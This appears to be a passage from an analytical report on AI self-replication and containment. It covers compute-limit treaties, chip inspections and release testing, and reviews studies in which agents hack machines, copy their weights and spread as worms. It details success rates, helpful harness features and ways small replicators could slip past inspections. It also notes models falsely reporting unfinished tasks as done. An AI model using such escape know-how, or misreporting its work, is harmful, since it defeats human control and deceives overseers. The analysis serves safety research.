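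A coordinated halt answers the displacement argument because the lead can't pass to a less careful developer that has also stopped, and inspections reduce what anyone could gain by continuing in secret. Replication gives the United States and China another reason to agree. Agents that escaped from a company in either country could spread through networks in the other, so neither country can protect itself just by being careful at home.

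But countries other than the United States and China also develop AI. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, it might take about six months for the nearest Chinese company to catch up. If China joined but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next-closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want the two countries to bring in nearly every other country by offering access to AI infrastructure and threatening sanctions.

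### How inspectors would check

Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and MIRI's plan relies on this. Governments would first find the chips that already exist, using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. They would track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because very few companies can make them. Owners could not keep more than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025), or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored site.

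Inspectors would check whether the chips at the monitored sites were running existing models or training new ones. They would need physical access at first, but tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips could later do some of the checking. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed hardware that would report its computing to an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Countries that stayed out of the agreement would lose access to advanced chips.

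The plan measures training runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations they use. It bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous. The open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the plan would ban new training runs of that size.

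A fixed limit gets weaker as training methods improve. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, after three years a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce as good a model as 8 × 10²⁴ does today. Aguirre would let the international agency lower the limit to compensate. MIRI's plan also restricts research into better methods, and relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers for enforcement. That restriction is probably the hardest part to verify, since a few people with a modest number of chips may be able to develop a useful idea.

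Favaro and Clark are less confident than MIRI that inspections would work. They point out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment. The inspections behind earlier arms treaties also took decades to build, and they don't think there is that much time. Both views can be right about different runs, because a run on 50,000 chips needs a large building and an enormous amount of electricity, while a run on 16 chips could take place in an office.

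### Training and copying that inspectors would miss

Sixteen H100s are too few to train a leading model in secret. Each can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40 percent of that, so together they would manage about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ a second. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each parameter and each token of training text. This gives the following times:

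| Training job | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s | Status under MIRI's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 5 minutes | Unmonitored |
| Largest unmonitored run | 10²² | 18 days | Unmonitored |
| Train a 30-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens | 9 × 10²³ | 4.5 years | Needs approval |
| Train a model like gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ | 25 years | Banned |

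The limits work well against large models but not against the small ones that Zhou and Freeman expect to spread across household devices. A developer could train a new 30-billion-parameter model without exceeding the 10²⁴ limit. The developer would need approval, but officials looking for superintelligence might see no reason to refuse it.

Fine-tuning is even harder to catch. The job in the first row could be a thousand worked examples of 10,000 tokens each, enough to teach an existing model a new skill or remove its refusals. It uses less than 1/5,000 of the computing power that triggers monitoring, and a single H100 could finish it in 75 minutes. The agents could do it themselves on a machine they had taken over.

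Inspectors would also struggle to spot the copies, because copying needs only inference, which the plan allows. Eight copies of the model in Palisade Research's tests could run on a legal, unmonitored set of 16 GPUs. Household devices are even harder to count. Around 800,000 of them would be needed to equal 16 H100s, based on the figures for the Kimwolf network.

The chip rules would do more against replicators that use the largest models. A copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro might need 48 to 96 H100s, too many for any unmonitored site. Its operators would have to hide it among legitimate customers in a monitored data centre or split it across many smaller sites, which would be slow and conspicuous. So a MIRI-style treaty could keep the most capable replicators rare while leaving small ones mostly unaffected.

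### Tests before developers release weights

To contain replication, a halt would need to limit models by what they can do as well as by how much computing went into them. The obvious addition is a test before release, since the weights can't be recalled afterward. Testers would fine-tune the model and give it a good harness, as other people will once they have the weights, and then check whether it could copy itself and keep the copies running. The rule would have to cover small models and models finished before the halt.

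In July 2026 Anthropic supported a milder version of this. It said that it did not want a ban on open-weight models, but that governments should require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Amodei, who set out the position, would not assume that open models would help defenders as much as attackers. In biology, for example, a model might quickly help someone make a dangerous virus, while a defence could take years to develop and distribute. Careful testing before release could show whether a model carries such a risk. The value of these tests against self-replication would depend largely on what counts as "sufficiently capable", because a threshold meant for the largest models would miss the small ones that spread most easily.

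A few days earlier, on 24 July, Nvidia's Jensen Huang had shared an open letter from 25 companies in support of open models, according to Fortune (2026). Willison counted 235 signatories by early August, including Amazon and eventually OpenAI. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. Its signatories argue that outsiders can't see when a closed model has failed, and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure" and weakens competition. They say open weights let many researchers look for flaws and build safeguards.

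Their point about closed models is a good one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, and a required test that only large companies could afford would make more of the world dependent on such companies. The comparison with open-source software is weaker when applied to replication. When someone finds a flaw in ordinary software and publishes a patch, most users will want to install it, but whoever runs a rogue agent has no reason to install a safety fix. Both camps have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to developers of every kind and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

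Tests would miss some dangerous models too. If testing caught 90 percent of the models able to replicate, and developers submitted ten such models, the chance that at least one would get through would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, and one is enough to start a population. Testing would still be useful because it would probably delay the first dangerous release and reduce the number of such releases, but it could not guarantee that agents never got a suitable model.

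### The antitrust suit and other obstacles

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They say slower progress makes the subscriptions less valuable.

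Most of the alleged coordination took place in public on 12 September, when Amodei published the first pacing essay and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded in agreement. The plaintiffs also point to the employees' statement from July. American cartel law covers agreements between competitors, not decisions that each makes alone, so the case will probably depend on whether this exchange amounted to an agreement. Public support for an essay is fairly weak evidence of an agreement, but a company's lawyers might still advise it to avoid private talks about pace while the suit is pending.

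Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption. Some critics of the industry are also suspicious. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse and argued that the companies could hold safety talks without an exemption. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead as well as protect the public.

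The suit threatens only some kinds of halt. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself, and that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation or an exemption. A halt required by law or treaty would therefore avoid their main complaint, but a government would have to want one. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation in September, describing efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". His administration also wants American companies to stay ahead of China. The financial stakes are also large. Axios reported in July that roughly 40 percent of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI.

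On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House also took steps that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline would let either government warn the other about replicating agents that had crossed the border, though it couldn't verify a halt.

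## How capable a model must be to copy itself

A halt that restricts only the largest models can't contain replication if small ones can already copy themselves. Researchers have tested whether models can copy themselves since 2023, and the tests have become much harder. In early 2025 the agents tested were copying themselves onto machines they had permission to use, and by spring 2026 they were breaking into machines before copying themselves onto them.

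### Copying to a machine the agent may use

Pan and colleagues at Fudan University tested 32 open-weight models, ranging from under 2 billion to 123 billion parameters. They put each model in the same general-purpose harness and told it to create a running copy of itself on a second machine. The two machines were isolated compartments on one server. The instructions included the login details, and the folder to be copied already contained scripts for starting the model. But the agent had to work out the steps, and the researchers had deliberately left some necessary software off the list of things to install. An attempt succeeded if the new copy was running at the end and answered a greeting.

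Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The two best, built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large, each succeeded seven times, even though Mistral Large is almost four times as large. The smallest successful models had about 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a good personal computer. The paper reports the success rate at that size as 10 percent in the introduction but 30 percent in the results.

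Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A system that succeeds three times in ten could have a true rate of about 11 to 60 percent, and one that fails all ten times could still have a true rate of up to about 26 percent. Some of the 21 systems that never succeeded may therefore have been able to copy themselves.

General ability seemed to matter more than size. Success rates rose with a model's score on LiveBench, a broad public benchmark (correlation 0.69), and no model with an average score below about 39 succeeded. Based on release dates, Pan and colleagues think some models may have been able to copy themselves as early as June 2024.

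These results surprised people because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested stronger models on parts of the same job and reported that the models could do very little of it. Pan and colleagues suspected that those models could do more than they had shown in the companies' harnesses. Their own harness made the model plan three steps ahead and list what was still missing before each action. They could not confirm the suspicion because the companies had not published enough detail, but it is still a good reason to treat any failure as specific to the model and harness tested.

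The test can be criticized as a simple file-handling task, since the agent had permission, a password and an available GPU, and a competent system administrator would find the job routine. Pan and colleagues reply, fairly, that the agent also had to install software and get the copy running. The criticism also assumes that file handling is easy for AI agents, but some much stronger models were bad at it in later tests. Still, the test does not show whether an agent could obtain a machine that nobody had offered it.

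### Testing the skills one at a time

AISI's *RepliBench* (April 2025) covers far more of the problem, but it tests four skills separately rather than in one continuous task: obtaining model weights, setting up copies on new machines, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping access to the machines while avoiding human control. Of the seven leading models tested on its 20 families of tasks, none could do everything. The best, according to Air and colleagues, was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 families and on the hardest versions of nine.

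That 50 percent is easy to misread, because the score is the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent and the tasks in a family are equally hard, a score of 50 percent corresponds to a success rate per attempt of only

1 − 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 6.7%

Suppose an agent has to complete four such steps in a row. With one attempt at each, it would complete all four about once in 50,000 runs. With ten attempts at each, it would do so about 6 percent of the time (0.5⁴). An agent at this level can therefore replicate only if it can fail many times without anybody stopping it.

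The models were good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency. They failed completely at a simulated bank-style identity check, and they struggled to get weights past realistic security or to set up copies that would keep running. Some results may understate what the models could do, because AISI found that some models reported finishing tasks they had not begun, and others identified the environment as simulated and then refused to continue.

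On 11 of the task families, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and AISI reports that two models had passed 60 percent by summer 2025. The models were still weakest at setting up copies and keeping them running, the steps closest to replication. Using *SOCK*, a benchmark that scores persistence separately from copying, Raizada (2025) also found significant obstacles to lasting replication, including agents losing track of what they had been doing.

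AISI designed the benchmark mainly to rule out self-replication, reasoning that a model that can't do the component tasks probably can't replicate itself. But as AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* notes, a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could self-replicate.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated the evidence for replication as "Speculative" because the Fudan study and RepliBench pointed in opposite directions. The two conflict less than they appear to, because the Fudan agents had to do only the copying, with a machine and a password supplied, while RepliBench also included identity checks, security measures and long-term survival, where models mostly failed. The review covers systems only up to mid-2025, so it omits the much stronger results of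 the following year.

### Breaking in before copying

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research published the first test that combined hacking with copying. An agent had to find a flaw in a web application on another machine, use it to gain full control of that machine, transfer a model and harness to it, and start the model. The agent knew which machine to attack but not what the flaw was. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The researchers ran over 1,000 experiments, and the table shows the results for the first target.

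| Model | Attempts | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, excluding refusals | Success rate, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
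| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (open-weight) | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B (open-weight) | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The number in each Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters. The three smaller models each ran on a single data-centre GPU.

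Air and colleagues quote the rates that exclude refusals. This is the right way to measure capability, but it greatly changes the rate for GPT-5.4, which refused more than half the time.

The Claude and GPT models installed Qwen3.5-122B instead of their own weights, so their scores measure how well a capable agent can install another model, not whether Claude or GPT could escape.

This also makes it misleading to compare GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B by their scores, which were both 33 percent. GPT-5.4 had to move the 119-gigabyte Qwen3.5-122B and did the whole job in one session. Qwen3.6-27B moved its own, much smaller weights and handed the copying to a second agent that started with an empty memory. The samples are also small, so either model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from the low twenties to the high forties in percent. But chance can't explain the rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6,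 because their plausible ranges are about 2 to 18 percent and 65 to 90 percent.

### Where the attempts failed

The closed models usually broke into the target but had more trouble with the later steps of copying. GPT-5 gained full control of the target in 45 of the 47 attempts it did not refuse. It moved the weights across in 20 of them but never got the model running. GPT-5.1 gained full control in 77 of 85 attempts and also produced no working copy. Opus 4 gained control in all 36 of its attempts but moved the weights in only eight.

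Almost all of Claude's improvement therefore came after the break-in. Opus 4.6 gained control about as often as Opus 4 had, but then moved the weights every time and got a working copy running in 29 of 35 cases. The kind of file handling that seemed simple in the Fudan test had held the leading models back in 2025. It was probably harder in Palisade's version, where the model was large and the agents had to work out how to move and start it.

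Qwen3.6-27B had more trouble with the hacking, gaining control in only 28 of 48 attempts. But 16 of those 28 (57 percent) led to a working copy, compared with 12 of 34 (35 percent) for GPT-5.4. If both had started with access to the target machine, the smaller model might well have produced working copies more often, though it also had less data to move.

Qwen3.5-122B failed most often when the hacking agent had to start a second agent to do the copying. The hacking agent gained control 30 times but started the second agent only 15 times, and nine of those produced a working copy. Air and colleagues think failures after the handover usually happened because the agent ran out of working memory or transfers took too long, not because it lacked ability. A better harness could probably fix some of these failures without changing the model.

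### Four machines in 2 hours 41 minutes

A single copy is much less worrying than a copy that makes another. Air and colleagues tested chain replication first by saving the state of a machine after a successful copy and then starting the new copy against a different target. For Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19 percent at the first hop, 9 percent at the second and 6 percent at the third, again excluding refusals. If each copy had only one try, all three hops would succeed about once in 1,000 times:

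0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001

The copies had the same weights as the original, so they were no less capable. The fall probably reflects differences between the targets, and perhaps the untidy set-ups left by earlier agents. Refusals were also erratic. The model refused none of 114 attempts at the second hop and 327 of 421 at the third. Air and colleagues attribute this to the name of one of the targets.

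The researchers then ran a chain of replications without stopping to save anything. They rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian one with a single set of instructions. The agent broke into the American machine, copied itself there and started the copy. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the Finnish copy did the same to the Indian one. Each target had a different security flaw. Nobody intervened, and the three hops took 2 hours 41 minutes, about 54 minutes each. The researchers stopped the experiment while the last copy was still running and able to continue.

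This run shows that a chain is possible but not how often one would succeed. At 33 percent per hop, three hops in a row would succeed about 4 percent of the time. The researchers had also set up the target machines in advance, so each copy found one with a GPU and a known flaw at the same address. In shorter tests where the agent itself had to launch the next agent, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 2 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.6-35B in 1 of 16, both about 6 percent.

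### How many tries a copy needs

A copy that keeps running can try again after a failure, so even a success rate of 6 percent can be enough to produce a successor. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, a copy needs 1/*p* tries on average to leave one successor, or about 17 tries at 6 percent.

| Success rate per try | Average tries per successor | Tries for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
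| 6% (Claude Opus 4) | 17 | 49 |
| 19% (Qwen3.5-122B) | 5.3 | 15 |
| 33% (Qwen3.6-27B, GPT-5.4) | 3 | 8 |
| 81% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 1.2 | 2 |

An average of one successor per copy is barely enough to sustain a population, and bad luck can easily wipe it out. If every copy made exactly 17 attempts, each with a 6 percent chance of success, and then stopped, about 35 percent of copies would leave no successor. A line that began with one copy would have about a 96 percent chance of eventually dying out. With 34 attempts per copy, the chance of dying out falls to about 18 percent. Launching ten copies at once would make it much more likely that at least one line survived.

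Time would not be much of an obstacle, since 17 tries of up to an hour each would take less than a day. Money would not be much of one either, at least for the smaller models. Air and colleagues put the rent for a suitable single GPU at $1 to $2 an hour, so three tries with Qwen3.6-27B would cost at most about $6.

The calculation assumes that the tries are independent. If an agent fails because it ran out of working memory, a second attempt on the same machine may well succeed. But an agent that can't find the flaw might fail 17 times in a row on that machine, and it would need 17 different machines to get the odds in the table. The calculation also assumes that nobody reacts to the failures, although security teams look for repeated, clumsy break-in attempts.

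### What the tests leave out

Palisade's targets were deliberately weak. Each had one flaw that was easy to exploit and none of the usual defences, such as limits on repeated requests or software that detects intruders. Each also stored login details for the whole machine inside the web application, which real applications rarely do. An attacker who broke into a real application would normally need several more steps to gain the same access.

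No comparable study has measured replication against defended targets. The nearest evidence is a real-world attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which lasted several days and is examined in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents were far more capable than a 27-billion-parameter model, and they were not copying themselves. But the attack makes it hard to argue that real security would stop every agent.

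The agents also did not have to find their targets, a step that Air and colleagues consider the most likely bottleneck outside the laboratory. The copies did not have to survive for long, since a run ended once the copy answered a request, and the longest chain took less than three hours. Nobody tried to find or remove the copies, and they did not have to pay for anything.

These omissions could matter more than the differences between models. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent has a 10 percent chance of finding a suitable machine on each try, and that half of all new copies survive long enough to be useful. Even with the 81 percent success rate of Opus 4.6, each try would then produce a useful copy only

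0.10 × 0.5 × 0.81 ≈ 4%

of the time, which is worse than Opus 4 managed on the easy version.

Some of the other limits suggest that success rates could be higher. Air and colleagues used ordinary coding harnesses and did not fine-tune any model for replication. Someone who wanted a replicator to spread would probably build a specialised harness and fine-tune the model. The newest models tested date from early 2026, and later ones would probably do better on the same test, although this extrapolates from models that were improving very quickly.

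### How fast small models are catching up

Claude's success rate rose from 6 to 81 percent in nine months, and GPT's rose from 0 to 33 percent in seven. Smaller open-weight models matter more for containment. Qwen3.6-27B runs on one GPU and completed the whole task about six times as often as Opus 4, which Anthropic had released a year before the study. Opus 4 had to install a larger model, so the gap in ability is probably narrower, but a small open model had at least caught up with a leading closed one in about a year.

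The two 35-billion-parameter Qwen models allow a cleaner comparison, because they are the same size and did the same task. The older one gained control of the target in 36 percent of attempts and the newer one in 81 percent, a difference too large to explain by luck. The older one never produced a working copy, while the newer one did so in four of 31 attempts. This difference could be luck, because if the two models were equally good, all four successes would still have gone to the newer one about 9 percent of the time.

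In a very different experiment, some models of around 30 billion parameters also succeeded. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) asked models to write a short program that trains a tiny new model. The new model must then be able to write out the same program and so produce a third generation. Five of nine flagship models managed this, as did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, Qwen3.6 27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B. None of the 18 models that Hintze ran locally succeeded, though they ran in a compressed form that may have made them worse. The result for Qwen is not very stable either, since Qwen3.8 27B failed.

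The offspring in that experiment can only reproduce, so they are not a threat. Hintze also found that it is not yet practical for a large model to replicate by teaching its knowledge to a successor, because this would take billions of words of text and days of GPU time even for a very small model. Copying the weights takes far fewer resources and preserves all of the original's abilities.

The threshold depends on how much help the agent gets. A 14-billion-parameter model from 2024 could sometimes copy itself onto a machine it was already allowed to use. By spring 2026, a 27-billion-parameter model could first break into a badly protected machine and then copy itself there. The prototype worm described earlier also ran on a model that fits on a single GPU. Cheap household devices are harder targets. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could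 do many of the steps required for these devices but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expected models of this size to match GLM-5.2 by the end of the year.

Nobody has established how capable a model must be to copy itself onto well-defended machines, so halting model progress might still keep agents out of them. A halt would come too late to protect easier targets, because anyone can already download Qwen3.6-27B, which is capable enough to copy itself onto those.

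## Whether copies can find machines and adapt without a better model

Palisade Research gave its agents the address of every machine they attacked. Agents spreading by themselves would have to find their own targets and, during a halt, deal with unfamiliar ones using the models they already had. Two studies from 2026 tested parts of this. In one, researchers released a worm into a simulated company network. In the other, Anthropic tried to get models running and spreading on cheap household devices.

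### A week in a 33-machine network

Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, built a contained network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices, some running Linux and some Windows. They started the worm on a single machine and gave it no information about the others or their flaws. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one data-centre GPU, and the researchers did not fine-tune it. They ran the experiment 15 times, each time for seven days without intervening.

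| Stage | Machines (average per run) | Share of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Worm identified the flaw | 31.3 | 95% |
| Worm gained administrator access | 23.1 | 70% |
| Worm started a copy of itself | 20.4 | 62% |

The paper gives the second share as 73.8 percent, but that seems to be a percentage of the 31.3 machines whose flaws the worm had identified. An average run produced about five generations of copies, and two of the 15 runs reached seven. The worm could rewrite its own code, so the researchers did not trust its logs and also checked the machines directly.

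The worm gained administrator access in 44 percent of attempts and then set up a copy on 88 percent of the machines it had broken into, so about 39 percent of attempts led to a copy. Over a week, it succeeded on a larger share of machines because other copies retried the ones that earlier attempts had failed to break into. Failed attempts cost the attacker nothing, since the worm was designed to run on stolen computing power. The averages imply only about 52 attempts per run (23.1 ÷ 0.44), or fewer than two for each machine. A longer run might therefore have reached more machines, although the ones left at the end were probably the hardest to break into.

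The number of infected machines rose roughly in a straight line at first, rather than exponentially, and then slowed as the worm ran out of easy targets. Steady exponential growth from one machine to 21 in a week would have meant doubling every 1.6 days, with half of the infections coming in the last day and a half. A network of 33 machines is too small to show how a worm would spread across the internet. Still, additional copies added fewer infections than the simple growth formula predicts, probably in part because they soon had few targets left.

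The worm had to find its own targets, which makes this a harder test than Palisade's. But every machine had at least one flaw planted by the researchers, and no security software was set to block the worm. Guan and colleagues call this density of flaws artificial and say they did not test whether the worm could find rare targets. If only one machine in ten had been vulnerable, the same success rate would have given the worm about two copies instead of 20, and it would have wasted time on 30 machines it could not enter. Two copies might be enough to keep it spreading if one of them gave it access to another network.

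### What the harness added

Small models lose track of long tasks, repeat things that have already failed and write faulty code. Guan and colleagues hypothesized that a harness could make up for what such models don't know. Their harness gave the model reference material suited to the target, recorded what the model had found, divided the work into stages, and made it give up on approaches that kept failing.

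The pattern of failures gives this hypothesis some support. The model identified the right flaw in 82 percent of attempts. When it then failed to exploit a flaw, it had usually chosen a suitable method but written faulty code (66 percent of failures). In another 25 percent of failures, it knew the kind of flaw but couldn't find exactly where it was. So the model's plans were usually sound, and its main weakness was carrying them out. The failures also show a limit of the harness, which helped the model much less with writing correct code than with deciding what to do.

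The harness helped most with the copying itself. The model kept making errors when installing the software it needed on bare machines, so the researchers wrote tools to do most of the installation. The model took over when the tools failed. The 88 percent success rate is for the model and these tools together.

People had arguably solved much of the replication problem for the worm. That matters for judging how clever the model is, but it doesn't make a worm much easier to contain, because each copy carries the tools and somebody only has to write them once.

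It is unclear how much of the improvement over earlier tests came from the harness, because Guan and colleagues also used a different model and different targets than the researchers who had found small models too weak.

### Targets the model had not seen

Guan and colleagues tested whether their worm needed a fixed set of attacks. Their test included two kinds of weakness: documented flaws in particular versions of software, and general weaknesses such as wrong settings or default passwords. The worm had no ready-made attacks for the general weaknesses, so it had to work them out from what it observed. Averaged across machines, it succeeded about as often with the general weaknesses (55 percent) as with the documented flaws (52 percent).

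This is the study's best evidence that a fixed model can adapt to its targets, but the ability was uneven. The worm's success rates were between 34 and 49 percent for web applications, Windows systems and stolen passwords, and considerably higher for familiar Linux services.

The worm was also tested on three extra machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model was trained. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61 percent), compared with 44 percent of attempts in general, probably because it had good instructions. For two of the three flaws, the researchers had added published instructions to the worm's reference library, and it succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts on those two.

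The worm therefore used flaws that other people had discovered and did not find new ones itself. How much it could keep learning during a halt would depend on its library. In the experiment, the researchers supplied the documents and the worm had no direct internet access. Outside the laboratory, someone would have to keep the library up to date, or the worm would have to find reliable instructions itself.

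### Where the worm's model ran

The worm copied itself to 20.4 machines in an average run, but those machines did not each have a copy of the model. Guan and colleagues had 30 GPUs and wanted to run several networks at once, so they served all inference in the main runs from a shared pool. Each infected machine ran the worm's program and sent its requests to the pool. The main runs therefore show that the program could spread, but not that the model could spread with it.

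In a separate test on machines with their own GPUs, the worm transferred everything, got the model running and launched a new copy in 22 of 32 trials (68.8 percent). With so few trials, the true rate could be from about 51 to 82 percent. These trials are the main support for Clark's description of the worm as self-sufficient.

Only five of the 33 machines in the main network counted as having a GPU. If these were as easy to break into as the rest, the worm would have entered three or four of them and, at a 68.8 percent success rate, got its model running on two or three. The other infected machines would have had to share those two or three. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a worm starting with a single GPU might spread more slowly than theirs did, because requests would pile up.

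### Eight devices and a server

Most machines don't have a data-centre GPU, so Zhou and Freeman at Anthropic asked whether a model could spread without one. They tested parts of the problem in separate experiments.

The first was about installing a model on unfamiliar hardware, which even people often fail to do. A 9-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, Qwen3.5-9B, had to install an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta on nine types of hardware. These ranged from a small hobbyist board to a computer with a powerful gaming GPU, according to 华尔街见闻. It succeeded on eight of the nine. Zhou and Freeman see this as the main advantage over ordinary malware, which can't adapt to a device its author didn't plan for.

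The second experiment used eight cloud machines set up to behave like Android devices, with a worm placed on one of them. The worm had to find the others, copy itself to each and get a model working there. GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth.

That near-perfect score comes from an easy version of the task that required no login, and Zhou and Freeman call it an upper bound on real-world results. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also notes that the researchers had removed some security steps.

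A more basic limitation is that the devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, so it directed the copying from a separate server and left the 8-billion-parameter model on each device. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread. The copies also didn't meet the definition of self-replication that Pan and colleagues used, which requires a copy to be separate from the original and have the same abilities.

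### What the critics got right

Kurtzer, the head of CIQ, said the experiment was "engineered to succeed". He pointed out the missing login and, according to Nolan, also objected that Anthropic's testing software had launched the AI programs and told them to spread. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) adds that he saw no self-replication, hacking or agency in the results. It also reports similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and The Register's Brandon Vigliarolo.

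Kurtzer is right that the test did not demonstrate self-replication, because GLM-5.2 never copied itself. Zhou and Freeman accept this too, writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*).

The complaint about the missing login is weaker. Without a login, the experiment provides almost no evidence about breaking into devices. But the Kimwolf network spread across cheap devices without a language model, so badly protected targets exist. A replicating agent could exploit the same kinds of weakness as ordinary malware and use its own abilities only to get a model running afterward.

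That the programs had instructions to spread matters least, because the experiment measured capability and not propensity.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, took the post as a reminder to watch for when a capability arrives. The test helps with this because it can be rerun on each new small model. Zhou and Freeman forecast that a small model will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, though they call this a rough estimate, and the deadline had not passed in early December. High scores on general benchmarks would not show that a small model had caught up, because small models mainly struggled to combine steps they could already do one at a time.

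Even a small model that matched GLM-5.2 would still have to run on the devices that it took over.

### Memory and speed

Zhou and Freeman ran Google's Gemma 4, a 26-billion-parameter model, on 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each, or $825 in all. No single box could hold the model, which takes up 26 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, because each had only 4 gigabytes of memory. The researchers divided the model up themselves, giving each box two of the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation.

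Every token had to pass through all 15 boxes in turn. At 0.39 tokens a second, 1,000 tokens (about a page and a half of text) would take 43 minutes. Suppose an agent has to write 100,000 tokens, an invented figure, to set up one copy, including failed commands and corrections. The boxes would take about three days to produce them, which fits Zhou and Freeman's expectation that such a population would take days to double. Reading long error messages would add to the time.

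Few homes contain 15 TV boxes, so a real copy would probably have to link devices in different homes, over slower connections than the local network in the experiment. It would also stop whenever one of its boxes went offline, unless another device held the same layers. If each box were available 95 percent of the time, all 15 would be available together only 46 percent of the time (0.95¹⁵). Spare boxes would solve this, but each copy would then need more devices.

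The same arithmetic shows why the largest models can't spread this way. The table is based on the assumptions that the number of machines a model needs is proportional to its size and that each machine adds the same delay.

| Model size | Weights at one byte per parameter | 80 GB GPUs needed for the weights | TV boxes needed | Time to write 1,000 tokens on the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 billion parameters (Anthropic's test) | 26 GB | 1 | 15 | 43 minutes |
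| 122 billion (largest model that Palisade's agents copied) | 122 GB | 2 | 70 | 3.3 hours |
| 3 trillion (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 3 TB | 38 | 1,730 | 3.4 days |
| 5 trillion (estimate for some leading closed models) | 5 TB | 63 | 2,900 | 5.7 days |

These figures are rough, and the GPU numbers are minimums because a model also needs working memory. Better software could make the boxes faster, and storing the weights in half a byte per parameter would halve the memory they take up. But an agent that takes several days to write a page of text is useless for breaking into anything, and it would still be very slow if it ran ten times faster.

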